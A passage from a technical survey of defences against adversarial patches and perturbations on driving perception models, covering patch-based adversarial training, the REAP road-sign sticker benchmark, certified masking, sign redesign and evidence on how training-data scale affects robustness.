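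Variety among the training patches seems to matter a great deal. Gittings and colleagues trained a second network to generate patches that would make the detector report a false object, while the detector learned to resist them. They used three detector designs and the everyday photographs of MS-COCO. Clean mAP stayed within one point of the undefended models' scores. The defence worked mainly against patches computed on the undefended network. Against these, a defended Faster R-CNN scored 33.1 mAP, close to its 36.4 with a patch of random noise and far above the undefended model's 3.9. When the attacker recomputed the patch against the defended network, the score fell to 5.6. The best defended model scored just under 20 against recomputed patches, compared with 12.7 for its undefended version. Gittings and colleagues suggest that the generator did not produce enough different attacks.

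### Patches combined with faint noise

*PBCAT* trains on both kinds of change at once. Each object in a training image has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, which covers 16% of the object's bounding box if the box is square. The method divides the patch into 64 pieces and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. Choosing them takes one gradient computation instead of a search. Pixel values in those pieces can change by up to 64/255, and noise of up to 4/255 covers the whole image. Each backward pass updates both the weights and the attack, so training takes about as much computation as standard training. The method starts from an adversarially trained backbone, following the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu in the previous section.

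The detectors trained on all 80 object classes of MS-COCO, but the main tests concern people. In one attack a person carries a patch, and in the other two the whole outfit has an adversarial pattern. The scores are average precision for people, with attacks recomputed against each model:

| Detector and training | Patch | Clothing (AdvTexture) | Clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
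| Faster R-CNN, noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, *PBCAT* | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, standard | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, noise only | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, *PBCAT* | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, standard | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, noise only | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, *PBCAT* | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

The combined training has the best score in every column for every detector, though for FCOS under the patch attack it is only four points better than no defence. On clean images, Faster R-CNN's score fell slightly on photographs of people, from 96.2 to 95.4, and rose from 86.4 to 92.5 on the synthetic scenes used for the clothing tests.

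Faster R-CNN trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended model, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8, and choosing the sensitive pieces raised it to 77.6. Perhaps the training patches were too weak on their own, since they could change each pixel by only a quarter of its range. In a version with 16 pieces, doubling the training patch's width lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4, possibly because a large patch hides too much of the object.

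It is uncertain how much of this carries over to road objects. Pedestrians have little reason to avoid detection by cars, so the clothing attacks matter more for surveillance cameras than for driving. The one test on all 80 classes, which include vehicles and stop signs, used patches covering 1% to 5% of each box. In that test, the combined training averaged 37.8, about six points above noise training. Most of the gains for people were much larger.

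### Stickers on 14,651 real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built *REAP*, a test specifically for road signs. It contains 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look from the camera's angle and adjusted the patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign's. They checked the rendering against real printed patches on 11 signs, each photographed in four scenes with different lighting.

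The attacker knows the detector's weights and designs one patch per type of sign from five example images. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong class. For the defence, Hingun and colleagues trained detectors on patches at random positions on signs, with five PGD steps per patch. Like Metzen and colleagues, they reused old patches as starting points. This table shows the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misread, before and after adversarial training:

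| Sticker on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 → 3.1 | 18.5 → 21.0 | 14.1 → 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 → 3.8 | 33.7 → 22.5 | 32.0 → 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 → 6.1 | 42.7 → 27.1 | 35.4 → 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 → 13.9 | 72.8 → 57.7 | 62.8 → 3.6 |

The smallest sticker makes an undefended detector fail on an extra 11 to 18 signs in a hundred, much less than earlier work suggested. Much of the difference comes from how realistic the test is. In a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 sign shapes, a sticker of the same size succeeded against Faster R-CNN 73% of the time when pasted onto a synthetic sign and 39% of the time on real ones. Lighting has the largest effect, and without the lighting adjustment the attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by another 15 points and YOLOF's by another 17.

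Still, two large stickers defeat the undefended detectors on at least half of the signs, and earlier demonstrations on stop signs used about that much area. The sizes in inches are also based on the large signs on American expressways, so the same sticker would cover a larger share of a smaller sign in town.

Adversarial training helps all three detectors, but very unevenly. With two large stickers, YOLOF still fails on 58% of signs. The trained DINO detector misses fewer signs with a sticker than without one, and Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the patches. If every training patch sits on a sign, the detector may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, a problem similar to the one that random placement in *PBCAT* is meant to reduce. It might then mistake a sticker on a wall for a sign, and a test that only puts stickers on signs would not reveal this.

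Hingun and colleagues also tried attacks that tailor a patch to each individual sign. On the 11-shape version, these succeeded against 16% of signs for the trained Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOF and 3% for DINO. They say their conclusion that the defence works is tentative. The defence's effect on accuracy for clean images is also unclear. The paper's closing discussion reports a drop of about five points of mAP, but its main results for 100 sign classes show clean mAP unchanged for two detectors and six points higher for DINO.

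### Training on masked signs

A sticker can also fail if the classifier can recognise a sign with part of it covered. The PatchCleanser defence blacks out parts of the image in turn and compares the classifier's predictions. If the classifier gives the correct label under every mask and every pair of masks, no patch that fits inside one mask can change the final prediction. This guarantee is proven, so it holds against adaptive attacks.

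With standard training, the masking method can certify few sign images, because a mask over the middle hides the digits of a speed limit. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, trained a classifier on masked images of German signs, with extra masks over the centre. This raised the share of test images certified against patches covering up to 2.4% of the image from 4.8% to 60.0%. Clean accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for a standard classifier without masking. Certifying an image takes 666 passes through the network, which would be a lot of computation for a moving car. The study used 2,000 test images and trained each model once. The images were of cropped signs, so a detector would still have to find the sign first.

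### Redesigning the signs

Many road signs differ only in a small black symbol, which makes them easy to confuse under attack. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, propose changing the symbols as well as the network. They add the set of sign designs $S$ to the developer's side of the problem:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x_S+\delta, y)\Big]$$

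Here $x_S$ is an image of a sign drawn to design $S$. The method first tries several pictograms for each sign, such as different drawings of a bicycle, and keeps the one that gives the most robust network. It then adjusts the pictogram's colour in small steps that lower the loss under attack, while adversarial training of the network continues. The sign's outer shape and red border stay the same.

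The widely quoted gain of 25 points is for faint noise over the whole image. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 classifier had a robust accuracy of 49.3% after adversarial training on the original signs and 74.4% on the redesigned ones. Against stickers covering about 5% of the image, its robust accuracy rose by 16 points, from 67.5% to 83.9%. A smaller network, MobileNet, gained 25 points against stickers, starting from a much lower 45.3%. Clean accuracy rose in every case. The gain does not depend on a particular network, since classifiers trained from scratch on the new designs did nearly as well.

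These figures come from synthetic images of seven sign classes, and colour accounted for most of the gain. In the optimised colours, red, green and blue were each close to fully on or fully off. Only eight colours fit that pattern, and white would not show up on a white sign, which leaves one colour for each of the seven classes. The German benchmark has 43 classes, so many signs would have to share similar colours, and the gain would probably shrink.

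People could read the new signs fairly well. In an online study with 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% on the original signs, 93% on those designed to resist stickers and 90% on those designed to resist noise. But the participants had just seen a legend explaining each sign, and they were not driving. The study also did not test colour-blind drivers, who might find a colour-based code harder to read than the original signs.

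Shua and colleagues say that the method is not ready for use on roads. A country would have to agree on new designs, replace its signs and teach drivers to read them. During the changeover, which could take many years, cars would need to recognise both versions, and an attacker could target an old sign. The two threats also led to different designs, and a road authority can put up only one. The proposal looks more realistic for new signs, or for markings meant mainly for machines, than as a way to protect the cars now on the road.

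## The case for larger and more varied training data

Every defence described so far requires the developer to choose an attack in advance, such as noise of a certain strength or a patch of a certain size. Standard training on ordinary driving data does not. The argument for relying on it is that networks are easy to fool because their training data covers too few situations, and that a broad enough training set would remove much of this weakness, even against attacks not yet devised.

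### The argument from coverage

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, compare the border that a network learns from its training set with the ideal border, which it could learn only from every image that might occur. The network mislabels images that fall in the gaps between the two borders, so an attacker only has to alter a correctly labelled image slightly to move it into a gap. More training data should shrink these gaps by bringing the learned border closer to the ideal one.

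More varied data should also help by removing accidental cues. If most of the stop signs in a training set stand in front of trees, the network learns to treat green pixels around a sign as evidence for "stop sign", and an attacker can change those pixels. In the earlier linear example, noise of 8/255 shifts the score by 3.1. If background pixels account for 40 of the weights' total of 100, and training on photographs from more places makes the network ignore them, the total falls to 60 and the shift to 1.9.

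One problem with this argument is that varied data only stops a network from relying on cues that fail somewhere in that data. The exact shade of a sign's red border might be a weak but genuine clue in every country. If so, more data would train the network to rely on it more, and faint noise could still alter it.

The other problem is that no dataset can contain every possible attack. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Even if the attacker can only raise or lower each value by the maximum allowed amount, there are $2^{3072}$ possible changes, a number with 925 digits. Broad data can therefore help only indirectly, if the network also learns to place the border between classes correctly in the gaps between the images it has seen.

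### An early test on small images

Other researchers had argued that adversarial training needs more data than standard training. Sun and colleagues asked whether a network also needs more data to resist attacks after standard training alone. They used handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They divided each training set into nested subsets, trained a network on each one, and attacked only the test images that the network had classified correctly. They extended each dataset beyond its original size with pictures from a generative network trained to imitate it.

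On all three datasets, resistance to attack first fell as the training set grew, even though clean accuracy rose. It began to recover only with much more data, soonest for the digits and latest for CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three. Sun and colleagues call the first phase a "robustness trap". A developer who collects a moderate amount of extra data may get a network that is more accurate but easier to fool. Sun and colleagues guess that the border between classes becomes more intricate as the network fits more examples, which leaves more places where a small change to an image can cross it.

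Resistance reportedly rose close to 100% eventually, but there are reasons to doubt this. The generative network had learned from the same photographs, so its pictures enlarged the training set but added little variety, and it is hard to see how they could cover anything the photographs did not.

The networks also became so confident that the gradients almost vanished. Under the usual logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At a score of 20, $1-p$ is about two billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero, leaving FGSM with no gradient to follow. Sun and colleagues argue that this is real robustness because they added no mechanism to hide the gradient, but gradient attacks fail on a flat loss whatever the cause. The Carlini-Wagner attack usually works on the raw scores, which do not flatten in this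 way, and resistance to it was the slowest to recover.

These were small classifiers, so a carmaker cannot use their turning points to work out how many images would be enough. But the early fall in resistance shows that more data can make a network easier to fool. Sun and colleagues also found that resistance dropped as the number of classes grew, and larger driving datasets often label more kinds of object.

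### Size, variety and match to the place of use

"More data" can mean a larger dataset, a more varied one, or one that better matches the place where the car will be used. A fleet that records the same motorway every sunny day adds many images but little variety. One night drive through snow adds more variety with far fewer images. A dataset of only roundabouts has little variety, but it may be the best preparation for driving on a roundabout.

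*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measures these effects separately for networks that steer and accelerate from a camera image. The tests used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes where the network controls the car. Test conditions differed from training conditions in up to three of five respects: town or countryside, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. The tests included no attacks, so the results apply only to natural changes.

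Increasing the size of a narrow dataset helped somewhat. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, was trained on rural summer drives in dry daylight. Increasing the number of recorded drives from five to fourteen raised its average success rate in unfamiliar conditions from 52.4% to 57.2%. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain of 11.8 points for the same increase, presumably averaged over different tests.

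More varied training data raised the success rate in unfamiliar urban conditions from 60.6% to 70.1%, but slightly lowered it in the conditions the network had trained on. Success also depended heavily on how closely the conditions of use matched those of training. Going from countryside to town, or from day to night, lowered success by about 31%, compared with about 7% for moderate rain.

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that recording a few hard conditions can make up for having a good deal less data. It is less clear which conditions to record. Networks trained on snowy winter drives performed best when one factor changed, but those trained on rural summer drives performed best over all the unfamiliar conditions.

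The largest gain came from data unrelated to these roads. Average success rose to between 84.0% and 88.5% when the driving network used features from a frozen model pretrained on a huge general image collection. These pretrained models also differ in design and training method, so the gain cannot be attributed to the data alone. The best of them needed more than two seconds per image, which is far too slow for driving.

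Testing a network on natural changes, such as rain and dusk, is a reasonable way to check the first half of the coverage argument, that broad training data leave fewer unfamiliar inputs. But a network that handles these changes may still fail on an input chosen to fool it. For general image models, increasing the amount of data alone seems to help only a little. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) found that ten times more data lowered attack success by about 3% on average.

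### Larger driving data under attack

*STEP*, a benchmark published in September 2025, compares how driving models trained on different data perform under attack. The models predict trajectories, so the results are only indirect evidence about networks that process camera images.

The study used two datasets, Argoverse2 and rounD. Argoverse2 is a large, general collection of traffic recordings, mostly from the United States. rounD is smaller and comes from German roundabouts, and the study used scenes in which a driver about to enter must either yield to a car already inside or go first. The study compared three versions of each of four predictors (AutoBot, Wayformer, FJMP and ADAPT). The first version was trained only on Argoverse2 and the second only on rounD. The third was trained on Argoverse2 and then fine-tuned on rounD, with a twentieth as many training passes as the second. The study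 tested every version on rounD scenes.

The attacks are of the kind that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, describe. Moving recorded positions directly can produce a path that no car could drive. The attacker therefore works out the acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ behind the recorded path, changes those, and rebuilds the path step by step:

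$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $v$ is speed, $\theta$ is heading and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. At 10 metres per second, an extra curvature of only 0.01 per metre moves the car half a metre sideways within a second. The method also limits changes to the car's future path, because otherwise the altered approach could make the original manoeuvre impossible, and the prediction that looked wrong would be right.

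*STEP* limited the displacement to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre and computed attacks against the rounD-trained versions of AutoBot, Wayformer and ADAPT. It tested every model on all nine resulting sets of altered inputs. FJMP's data preparation blocks the gradient, so it was tested only on attacks computed against other models. The table shows the average displacement error in metres for the best of six predicted paths, first without an attack and then as a range over the nine attacks.

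| Predictor | Argoverse2 only | Argoverse2, then rounD | rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 5.0 → 9.3–9.4 | 1.9 → 12.3 | 1.6 → 14.5 |
| Wayformer | 3.2 → 8.2–8.5 | 1.3 → 9.3–9.6 | 1.4 → 10.2–10.3 |
| FJMP | 5.8 → 6.5–6.9 | 2.6 → 12.0–12.1 | 2.0 → 12.5–12.7 |
| ADAPT | 3.1 → 3.1–3.6 | 1.8 → 1.8–2.4 | 1.7 → 1.6–2.3 |

Under attack, AutoBot's error nearly doubles when it is trained on Argoverse2 and grows almost ninefold when it is trained on rounD. For the first three predictors, the Argoverse2 version also has the lower error in metres under attack, so its smaller relative increase is not due only to a larger starting error. *STEP* suggests that the size and diversity of Argoverse2 could explain its advantage.

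ADAPT does not fit the pattern. Its rounD version has a lower error than its Argoverse2 version, both without an attack and under every attack. When the attacker targets the rounD version directly and may move the car by a metre, the error rises by 34%, from 1.7 to 2.3 metres. ADAPT's robustness seems to come mostly from its design.

### Other explanations for the Argoverse2 advantage

Argoverse2 differs from rounD in size, variety, country and road layout, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters. A fairer test would be to train one version of the model on a random sample of Argoverse2 the same size as rounD. If that version resisted the attacks as well as the version trained on the full dataset, the advantage over rounD would come from variety, country or road layout rather than size.

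The Argoverse2 models also predict poorly on these roads without any attack. AutoBot is off by 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. A predictor that ignored its input would show no deterioration under attack, but it would be useless. Some of the apparent robustness may have a similar explanation, because a model that has learned little about roundabouts has less accuracy to lose. Under attack, the "more robust" versions of AutoBot and Wayformer are still off by 8 or 9 metres, which makes them unusable.

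This objection does not apply to the fine-tuned models, which were trained on both datasets and predict ordinary rounD traffic well. They lost most of the Argoverse2 advantage, though they should have kept most of it if broad data protected them. FJMP's error under attack is about 12 metres after fine-tuning, almost as bad as with rounD alone. AutoBot kept a little over two metres of its five-metre advantage. Wayformer provides the best evidence for broad data, because its fine-tuned version beats the rounD-only version both without an attack (1.27 metres against 1.36) and under all nine attacks, by 0.6 to 0.9 metres. Even so, the improvement under attack is small next to an error of about ten metres.

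The attacks were white-box only for the rounD versions of the three targeted models. The Argoverse2 and fine-tuned versions were tested with transfer attacks, which usually do less damage. Recomputing the attacks against each version might reduce or remove the Argoverse2 advantage.

The errors are odd, though. For the rounD version of AutoBot, all nine attacks produce errors between 14.47 and 14.49 metres, whether the attacker targeted AutoBot or another model, and whether the car could move by a quarter of a metre or a whole one. Wayformer does slightly worse under attacks computed on ADAPT than under attacks computed on itself, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. A larger budget should also increase the error, as it does for ADAPT, whose error under attacks computed on it rises from 1.8 to 2.0 to 2.3 metres.

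Some feature shared by all the altered inputs plausibly does much of the harm to the other three predictors, though *STEP* does not draw this inference. *STEP* smooths the altered paths to keep their curvature and acceleration reasonable, and suggests that this may be why some attacks made ADAPT slightly more accurate. The same smoothing could hurt a model that relies on fine detail in the original rounD tracks. A model trained on Argoverse2 never learned that detail, so it would lose less. The comparison would then mostly measure how well each model copes with processed data, and only partly how well it resists an attacker.

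A simple check would be to pass the rounD paths through the same procedure with the displacement set to zero. If AutoBot's error were still near 14 metres, the attack itself would explain almost none of the damage. *STEP* reports no such run. The result would also affect the benchmark's warning that an attacker need not know which model a car uses, because that warning is based on the same errors.

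Chance may also have affected the results of the attack comparison. When *STEP* trained each predictor nine times on different splits of Argoverse2, AutoBot's results varied widely but Wayformer's were stable. The attack comparison gives a single figure for each combination of model, training data and attack, with no measure of that variation.

### Unlabelled street images for a detector

A 2024 experiment closer to the camera's task added unlabelled street images from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, to the 7,481 labelled training images of KITTI. Two detectors already trained on KITTI labelled the nuScenes images automatically, and the procedure kept only objects that both found with enough confidence. A Faster R-CNN detector then trained on the combined set. Automatic labelling is attractive for carmakers, who can collect far more street images than they can pay people to label.

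The experiment also used stronger data augmentation, which randomly changed the images' colours, rotated and sheared them, and cut out areas. Its main result combines the extra images with this augmentation, which together raised the detector's average score on KITTI images with artificial snow, fog, frost or sensor noise from 55.4 to 62.3 mAP. The extra images account for about 1.5 points of that gain and the augmentation for the other 5.4. The experiment apparently did not test the augmentation without the extra images, so part of the augmentation's effect might depend on having more images.

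The contribution of the extra images also depended heavily on how confident the two detectors had to be. Here are the changes in mAP from adding the images without the stronger augmentation:

| Confidence required | Clean images | Snow, fog, frost and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | higher (amount not stated) | +1.5 |
| 0.7 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| 0.9 | +4.4 | +2.0 |

There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should be harmful, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance. In a separate comparison, a detector trained on 1,624 of the newly labelled images did better in snow, fog and noise than one trained on all 8,120, but worse on clean images. This resembles the robustness trap described by Sun and colleagues, but wrong automatic labels could also explain it, since a larger set contains more of them.

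The experiment's "black-box attacks" are snow, fog and noise. Nobody adjusts these to fool a particular network, so they are not evasion attacks in the usual sense. The tests used them at their mildest setting.

The experiment did include two real patch attacks, each using a 100 by 100 pixel square in the top left corner of the image, away from the objects. A Faster R-CNN with ordinary pretraining lost 5.8 points of mAP to one patch and 1.2 to the other. With self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by matching different versions of the same one, the detector lost at most 0.2 points, even before training on any nuScenes images. The extra street images therefore had almost no loss to reduce, and testing their value against patches would require a stronger, adaptive attack.

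## How much data adversarial training needs

Adversarial training may work best with larger datasets. On this view, adversarial training is the right method, but learning to resist attacks takes far more examples than learning the task itself, and the usual datasets are too small.

Overfitting in one experiment suggested that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a large network on PGD examples made from CIFAR-10. The network was large enough to learn to classify almost all of its training images correctly under attack. On new images, it classified about 87% correctly without an attack but only 47% under attack. On handwritten digits, the gap in robust accuracy between training and new images was small, and robust accuracy was around 90%.

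### Why resistance takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple model in which one can work out the number of examples exactly, up to constants. An image is a list of $d$ pixel values and belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$:

$$x = y\,\theta^\star + \sigma z$$

Here $\theta^\star$ is a fixed pattern whose entries are typically about 1 in size, $z$ is random noise drawn independently at each pixel, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The learner is not given the pattern, but it can estimate it by multiplying each training image by its label and averaging the results. It can then use this average as its weights.

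Suppose, with invented numbers, that images have 10,000 pixels, the noise has strength 5, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.25. After one training example, every weight is mostly noise. But over all the pixels, the useful parts add up to a score of about 10,000, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves an uncertainty of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right on unaltered images.

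The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack, because the attack shifts the score by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the linear example in the first section. The sum is about 40,700, so the shift is about 10,200, and the classifier gets roughly half of the attacked images wrong. With four training examples, averaging halves the noise in the weights. The shift falls to about 5,400, and the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

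In general, when the noise is just weak enough for one example to give good clean accuracy, the number $n$ needed for good robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. For images with a hundred times as many pixels, the requirement is roughly ten times larger. The lower limit applies to every possible training method. When examples are few, the best estimate of the pattern is so faint that no entry exceeds the attacker's budget. The attacker can then subtract that estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other, after which nothing in the training examples helps to tell the two classes apart.

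Real images differ from this model in many ways, and the constants are unknown, so a carmaker cannot use the formula to calculate how many street scenes it needs from its camera's resolution. The result also depends on the type of image. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every pixel is fully black or fully white. Rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme then removes the attack, and one example is enough again. Adding a similar rounding layer to networks for handwritten digits greatly reduced the number of examples they needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Like CIFAR-10 images, street photographs contain continuous shades, so rounding probably won't help a driving network.

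Experiments on real images match the main prediction. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

The Gaussian model is a limited argument for adversarial training, though, because its learner averages only ordinary examples, not attacked ones. The theorem that robustness needs more data is equally compatible with the previous section's claim that enough ordinary data would make a model robust without adversarial training. Choosing between the two views requires training real networks with and without adversarial training on the same extra images.

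### Extra images without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran that comparison. They started from the observation that a network resists an attack when its output stays the same across all permitted changes to an image, and checking this does not require the correct label. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images with standard training.
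2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled images.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

Step 3 uses a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x+\delta)\big)$$

The second term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far an attack can move the network's predicted probabilities $p_\theta$ from their values on the clean image. Only the first term uses the label $y$.

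Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on the test images, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks and the strongest attack tried on each model:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, with the extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
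| Standard self-training, with the same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row is strong evidence against relying on ordinary data alone. Training on eleven times as many images gave a standard network no resistance to PGD, but it raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by seven points. This result does not rule out some benefit at a much larger scale, which a later section discusses. The detector in the previous section's automatic labelling of nuScenes images also had standard training, so that procedure would probably do little against attacks spread over the whole image.

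Wrong labels did little harm. On SVHN, with a budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 images with automatic labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. True labels raised it to 86.4%. The Gaussian model may explain this small difference. If the first network labels 70% of new images correctly, the 30% with wrong labels cancel part of the contribution of the correctly labelled ones, but the average still contains the true pattern at 40% of its strength, and the noise keeps shrinking as images are added.

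The extra images do have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues took theirs from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and used a classifier to pick those resembling CIFAR-10's ten classes. Robustness still improved noticeably when half of the added images were random. Returns were already diminishing at this scale, since the first 100,000 images produced roughly half of the total gain. However, Carmon and colleagues warn that imperfect tuning makes the trend hard to judge.

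Carmakers are well placed to use this method, because their fleets can record unlabelled images with the same cameras that the detector will use. But the evidence comes from small images with one object each. A detector's automatic labels can also omit an object, and adversarial training would then teach the network to keep missing it.

### Generated images and the limits of scale

Comparing results from different years requires a common attack. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it. In all but one of 49 cases, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported, and in 13 it was lower by more than ten points. Carmon and colleagues' model held up fairly well, with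 a score of 59.5% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack.

Later work replaced collected photographs with pictures from generative models, which can produce as many as a developer has the computing power to use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this can go on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, their fitted formula for the loss (a mix of clean and attacked loss) becomes

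$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Poorer images raise both $B$ and $E$. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ remains however large they become.

According to the formula, if the generated images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate as computation increases. With a hundred times more computation, the network should be about ten times larger and train on about ten times more images. The previous record holder reached a robust accuracy of 70.7%, but its network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with a similar amount of computation and a network less than a third of the size. Their best model trained on 500 million samples and reached a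 robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier doubts about the generated images in Sun and colleagues' experiments, since a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 can add little variety. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on generated images, and it still had a robust accuracy of 71.7%. This is probably because adversarial training overfits to individual images, so new images help even when they add no variety. If so, dataset size matters for adversarial training independently of variety.

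The returns are small, however. Going from half a million extra images to 500 million samples and using a much larger network raised robust accuracy by about 14 points. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, and that training a network to match them would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

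They attribute the ceiling to attacked images that no longer show the original object. They gave the 2,629 test images that fooled their best model to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, and judged 727 invalid, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. The panel was very small, and the ceiling could be quite different for larger photographs, since these images are only 32 pixels wide.

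On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, the usual attack budget is 4/255. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* claimed a record accuracy of 38.6% under AutoAttack. Little more than a year later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, using a network with a billion weights and about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. These images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption.

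Wang and colleagues made this practical by doing most of the training on shrunken images with a two-step attack, followed by a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two percentage points.

Comparing only the two records overstates how much of the progress came from the billion images. The best earlier result was about 59.6%, 11.4 points below the new one, so roughly two thirds of the rise since October 2022 came before the new result. Wang and colleagues credit some of that earlier progress to larger networks. They achieved their own gain with both more data and a network five times larger than any before it.

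Progress then seems to have slowed. In October 2025, Wu, Huang and colleagues reached 71.5% on ImageNet using generated images, in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. These scores all predate 2026, and newer models may have passed them. They are also all for classifiers under faint noise. A natural next step for driving would be to build a detector on one of these networks, since Li, Chen and Hu got their largest gain from a backbone adversarially trained on about a thousandth as many images.

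### When adversarial training makes things worse

With too little data, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than standard training does, even against the attack used in training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) showed this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for what they call directed attacks, which remove some of the information that identifies the object. Examples include a sticker over part of a sign, a mask and motion blur.

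They proved it for a linear classifier. One pixel carries the class, with a value of $+r/2$ or $-r/2$, and all the others are random noise. The attacker can change the informative pixel by up to $\epsilon$, which is too little to change its sign, so a classifier that looked only at that pixel would never fail. But when there are fewer examples than pixels, the noise also happens to separate the training examples perfectly. The classifier that separates them by the widest margin therefore uses both, in the ratio

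$$(r-2\epsilon)\,:\,2\gamma$$

where the first number is the weight on the informative pixel, $\gamma$ is the margin that the noise alone provides, and $\epsilon$ is the budget used in training (zero for standard training). During adversarial training the attack makes the informative pixel look less useful, so the classifier relies more on accidental patterns in the noise.

The effect can be large. With 1,000 pixels, 50 examples, noise of strength 1, $r=12$ and a budget of 4.5, the noise margin is about 4.5. The ratio is therefore 12 to 9 after standard training and 3 to 9 after adversarial training. By the paper's formula, the error under attack rises from roughly 2% with standard training to 31% with adversarial training.

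A model's robust error is at most its clean error plus the share of images on which an attack changes its answer. Adversarial training lowers that share, but with few training examples it can raise the clean error by more.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal in neural networks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and attacked them with a black mask of two by two pixels, about 0.4% of the image. Adversarial training gave a higher error under attack than standard training when there were few training images, but a lower error when there were many.

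Stickers on road signs are attacks of this kind, so the result matters for the patch defences described earlier. In the *REAP* tests, adversarial training helped all three detectors overall. But a dataset with thousands of pictures of speed-limit signs may contain only a few of a rare warning sign, and patch training could make the detector worse on that sign while improving the average. Developers would have to report robust accuracy for each class to show whether this happens.

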